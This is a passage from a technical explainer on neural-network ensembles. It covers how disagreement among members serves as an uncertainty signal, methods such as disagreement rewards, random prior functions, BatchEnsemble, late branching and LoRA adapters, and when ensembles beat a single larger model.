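The mean score rose at least fivefold on every dataset, but detection of unfamiliar images clearly improved only on CIFAR-10. The score became worse at detecting errors on all three datasets, slightly on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and substantially on SVHN. Accuracy did not fall, and calibration error fell by more than half on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but rose on MNIST.

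These figures average over every combination of network size and training set size, including very small training sets. Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from cases in the hole, where an ordinary ensemble can score house numbers lower than familiar photographs, so an engineer with a large training set might gain less.

Some of the added disagreement has nothing to do with missing knowledge. If p(y) is the true probability of class y for an image, a member that minimises the conflictual loss exactly predicts

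q(y) = p(y)/(1 + λ) for y ≠ c, and q(c) = (p(c) + λ)/(1 + λ).

For an image that certainly shows a cat, the member assigned to cats gives "cat" a probability of 1. Each of the other nine gives it 0.952 and puts the remaining 0.048 on its own assigned class. Their disagreement score is 0.099 nats, even though the image is unambiguous. An image equally likely to show a cat or a dog scores 0.088 nats. This built-in disagreement is slightly higher on the clear image than on the ambiguous one, which may be one reason the score became worse at detecting errors.

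### Rewarding disagreement directly

Engineers can also add a reward for disagreement to the training loss. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded a copy of a language model in this way, the copy separated from the original five-eighths of the way through training. The original continued its ordinary training, while the copy minimised

its own loss − 2λ × spread between the two models.

With λ = 1, this is equivalent to training the copy to minimise the loss of the pair's pooled prediction. The table shows the results in bits per byte (one bit is 0.693 nats) for a model with 2.8 million parameters.

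| Pair | Average loss of the members | Spread | Loss of the pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and ordinary copy | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| Original and rewarded copy, λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| Original and rewarded copy, λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Two separately trained models | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

With λ = 1, the members become weaker, which cancels nearly all of the added spread. Separate training gives a larger spread without weakening them. The experiment covers only copies that share most of their training, so it does not show how the reward would affect networks trained separately from the start.

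Abe and colleagues trained whole ensembles of image classifiers with rewards for disagreement. They tested four measures of disagreement on 574 ensembles, and reversed the reward in some of them to make the members more alike. Encouraging disagreement improved performance in 73 percent of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Among the 134 ensembles of large networks, it worsened performance in 61 percent and had no significant effect in another 29 percent. Discouraging disagreement was usually harmless in large networks. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5 percent accuracy, compared with 71.1 percent under a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2 percent under a strong one.

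Network size matters because large classifiers are usually confident and right. Suppose three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.98. If one drops to 0.70 to create disagreement, the pooled probability falls to 0.89 and the pooled loss rises about sixfold. Small networks make more hesitant or mistaken predictions, and making those predictions differ can help because the errors partly cancel. Errors can also cancel in regression, where predictions of 8 and 12 average to a correct 10. Abe and colleagues found that large regression ensembles could benefit from the reward for disagreement.

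The reward would help an alarm if it increased disagreement mainly on images the ensemble gets wrong. Abe and colleagues tested this by checking how an ordinary ensemble classified each image. It had correctly classified most of the images on which disagreement increased. An alarm based on that disagreement would therefore flag many correct predictions.

Combining different architectures makes an ensemble's members disagree without weakening them, and it improved ensembles slightly. Choosing stronger networks helped far more, even though these agreed more with each other.

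### Random prior functions

Differences between the networks' starting functions can disappear during training, for example through weight decay. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that preserves such differences. Each member k predicts the sum of two networks,

fₖ(x) + pₖ(x).

The prior function pₖ is a randomly drawn network that stays fixed while training adjusts fₖ so that their sum fits the data. Given enough capacity, each fₖ compensates for its own pₖ at the training inputs, so the members agree there. Away from the data, training does not require fₖ to cancel pₖ, so the members can continue to disagree.

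This procedure produces exact draws from the Bayesian posterior if the model is linear in its weights and the prior and noise are both Gaussian with known variances. Each member must also be trained on its own copy of the labels with fresh noise added, and with a penalty on its trained weights whose strength is the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

For example, suppose a model predicts w · x, the prior for w has mean zero and variance 1, and the noise variance is 1. The only observation is y = 2 at x = 1. A member draws a prior weight a and label noise e, then chooses its trained weight b to minimise

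(2 + e − a − b)² + b².

The solution is b = (2 + e − a)/2, so the member's total weight is a + b = (2 + e + a)/2. Across many members, the total weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which match the Bayesian posterior exactly. If the engineer left out the label noise, the variance would be 0.25, half the correct value.

The proof does not cover neural networks that learn their own features, because they are not linear in their weights, so the evidence for them is experimental. Osband and colleagues found that reinforcement learning systems did much better with prior functions than with ordinary ensembles. Before a system has received any reward, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, so nothing prompts the system to explore. With prior functions, the members are likely to make different predictions about situations the system has not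 encountered.

Prior functions could also counter the effect of width. The engineer sets the scale of pₖ separately from the size of fₖ, so widening fₖ would not automatically shrink the members' disagreement far from the data. But the engineer must choose that scale well, because it determines the size of that disagreement, just as the scale of the starting weights does in Young's linear model. Prior functions would not help with Young's hidden switch, because the training data in that example cover all the inputs and the best prediction for every member is still 0.5.

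Repulsive ensembles, a related method, add a training term that pushes the members apart. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), this term should have a strength of 1 in the idealised case where the members approximate the posterior. In practice, engineers can tune the strength to control how much the members differ. The resulting score then depends partly on a setting they chose, as it does with prior functions.

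### Members that share weights or training

Separate training is expensive, so engineers often let the members share something. BatchEnsemble shares most of the weights. Each layer has one weight matrix W, and member i multiplies it entry by entry by a small correction of its own:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ).

Here rᵢ is a list with one number for each output of the layer, and sᵢ is a list with one number for each input. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need about 1.01 million numbers instead of 4 million.

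Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, found that BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagree. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured an average disagreement of 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for a deep ensemble. On images of house numbers, the figures were 0.010 and 0.277. BatchEnsemble detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.888, about the same as a single network's 0.893 and below the deep ensemble's 0.924. Earlier work with larger networks and longer training reported better results for BatchEnsemble but did not measure disagreement. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of that improvement came from capacity rather than ensembling.

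Other methods save computation by taking all the members from one training run. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, snapshot ensembles, whose members are copies of one network saved at different times, have intermediate diversity. In another design, the members share every layer except the last, so they can differ only in how they turn the shared features into predictions. It is not known how strongly the shared training makes them converge.

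In late branching, several copies of a partly trained model continue training on the same remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread this loses, using byte-level models. They trained each model on 200 bytes of text per parameter and made copies after 1, 5, 25 and 125 bytes per parameter. If b is the branching point and T the full length of training, the lost share of the spread is approximately

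1 − R = 0.857 (b/T)^0.445,

where R is the share that remains, compared with two fully independent runs. The next table applies this law to a pair of models. Sharing half the training saves only a quarter of the pair's total cost, because the second half must still run twice.

| Share of training in common | Training cost saved | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 6% | 34% |
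| 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 62.5% | 31% | 70% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

Because the exponent is below 1, sharing even a little early training removes a disproportionate amount of the spread. Sharing an eighth of the training loses about a third of the spread and saves only 6 percent of the compute. The law predicts a loss of 86 percent when the models share all their training, but the actual loss would be 100 percent because the models would be identical. The row for 90 percent is an extrapolation, since the latest branch came at 62.5 percent. The experiment also had only one original model at each size.

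The spread of the latest branches hardly fell as the models grew, with a fitted exponent of 0.039 compared with 0.134 for independent models. But at every size, the branches had less than 40 percent of the spread of independent models. A score that stays steady as models grow can therefore still miss most of the disagreement that separately trained models would show.

Adapter ensembles share even more. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weights and adds a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, to some of its weight matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so every adapter begins with the original model's predictions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that pairs of adapters trained from the latest branching point kept only 9 to 18 percent of the independent spread, while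 full copies from the same point kept 25 to 38 percent.

Even when their rank was raised to half the model's width, pairs of adapters kept less than half the spread of full copies. The pooled prediction of two adapters was also worse than the prediction of a single model trained further on all its weights. The adapters used different optimiser settings from the full copies, so the size of the correction may not be the only cause. Other researchers have reported good diversity for LoRA ensembles in classification, but they compared these ensembles with fine-tuned models that also shared their pretraining.

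### Several networks or one larger one

An ensemble of separately trained networks is worth the compute only if it does better than one larger network. Early studies of image classifiers gave reasons to doubt that it does. Kobayashi, von Oswald and Grewe (2021) reported in *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles* that enlarging the members of an overparameterised ensemble can worsen its test loss, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. Longer training had a similar effect, so they suggested that ensembles may benefit from early stopping.

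A year later, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues concluded in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that one larger network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble. They compared ordinary test photographs with shifted ones, such as photographs of the same classes from another source. Ensemble members disagreed more on the shifted photographs, but the difference nearly vanished when they compared only images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. Disagreement therefore added little to what a single network's uncertainty showed. These tests used familiar classes, so they don't rule out a benefit for new kinds of input.

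In language models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles eventually overtake larger single models. Suppose a pair of models with N parameters each competes with one model of 2N parameters, and all three train on the same data. Pooling the pair lowers the loss by half the corrected spread, cN^−γ. Doubling the size lowers it by the improvement that the usual scaling law predicts. The pair wins if

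½ c N^−γ > a (1 − 2^−α) N^−α,

where a and α describe how the loss of a single model falls with size. Because α is larger than γ in the fitted families, the right-hand side shrinks faster, and the pair must win beyond some size if both laws continue to hold.

That size may be very large. For Pythia models with 405 million parameters, pooling two models lowers the loss by about 0.015 nats per byte, while doubling the size would lower it by about 0.03. The exponents are so close that each tenfold increase in size reduces the ratio of doubling's gain to pooling's by only about 11 percent. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the two gains become equal for Pythia between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member, thousands of times larger than the models used for the estimate. For DataDecide models trained on C4 text, they estimate 20 billion to 750 billion when training computation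 is held equal. Both ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the irreducible loss, so the true uncertainty is wider.

Most of the measured ensembles still performed worse than the larger model. For example, pooling two byte-level models of 21 million parameters each lowered the loss from 0.859 to 0.844 nats per byte, and adding a third lowered it to 0.839. A single model of 51 million parameters, smaller than the three combined, had an estimated loss of 0.813.

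In one exception, two DataDecide models of 371 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.5594, lower than the 0.5650 of a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text. A 598-million-parameter model trained on 24 percent more text, with nearly the same training compute as the pair, matched their loss. All of these models were taken from partway through training, so the comparison does not show which approach would do better after full training. Ensembles also beat larger models more often on specialised material, where their members disagree more.

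Ensembles do better when data are scarce and computation is plentiful. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Large models eventually overfitted with ordinary settings, so the team used up to about 30 times the standard weight decay. They then fitted curves to estimate the loss each approach would reach with unlimited computation.

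| Approach | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One ever-larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters, with settings tuned for a single model | 3.34 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more, ever-larger models | 3.17 |

Three of the 300-million-parameter models were enough to beat the 3.43 estimated for a single model of unlimited size. The members must be large enough, because no number of 150-million-parameter models could match that figure. The best settings for an ensemble used more passes through the data and less weight decay than was best for one model. These settings make each member overfit more, which Kim and colleagues suggest helps the members learn different aspects of the data. Making each member somewhat worse improved the ensemble here, unlike with the disagreement rewards.

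Two later papers also study repeated data. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained on 100 million tokens and found that ensembling allowed the loss to keep falling as they used more computation. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) shows that the advantage of ensembles can depend on how large the single model is allowed to be. In its simulations, ensembles outperformed a single model at large compute budgets when the single model's width was capped, but a single model allowed to be up to 16 times wider outperformed ensembles of up to 32 members at the original cap.

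Running an ensemble also takes more computation for each prediction. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation, which trains one small model on text generated by a larger system. They distilled eight models with a pooled loss of 3.32 into a single model with a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. The distilled model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement and needed an eighth of the computation to run. But a single model can't provide a disagreement score, so anyone who needs one must still run all eight.
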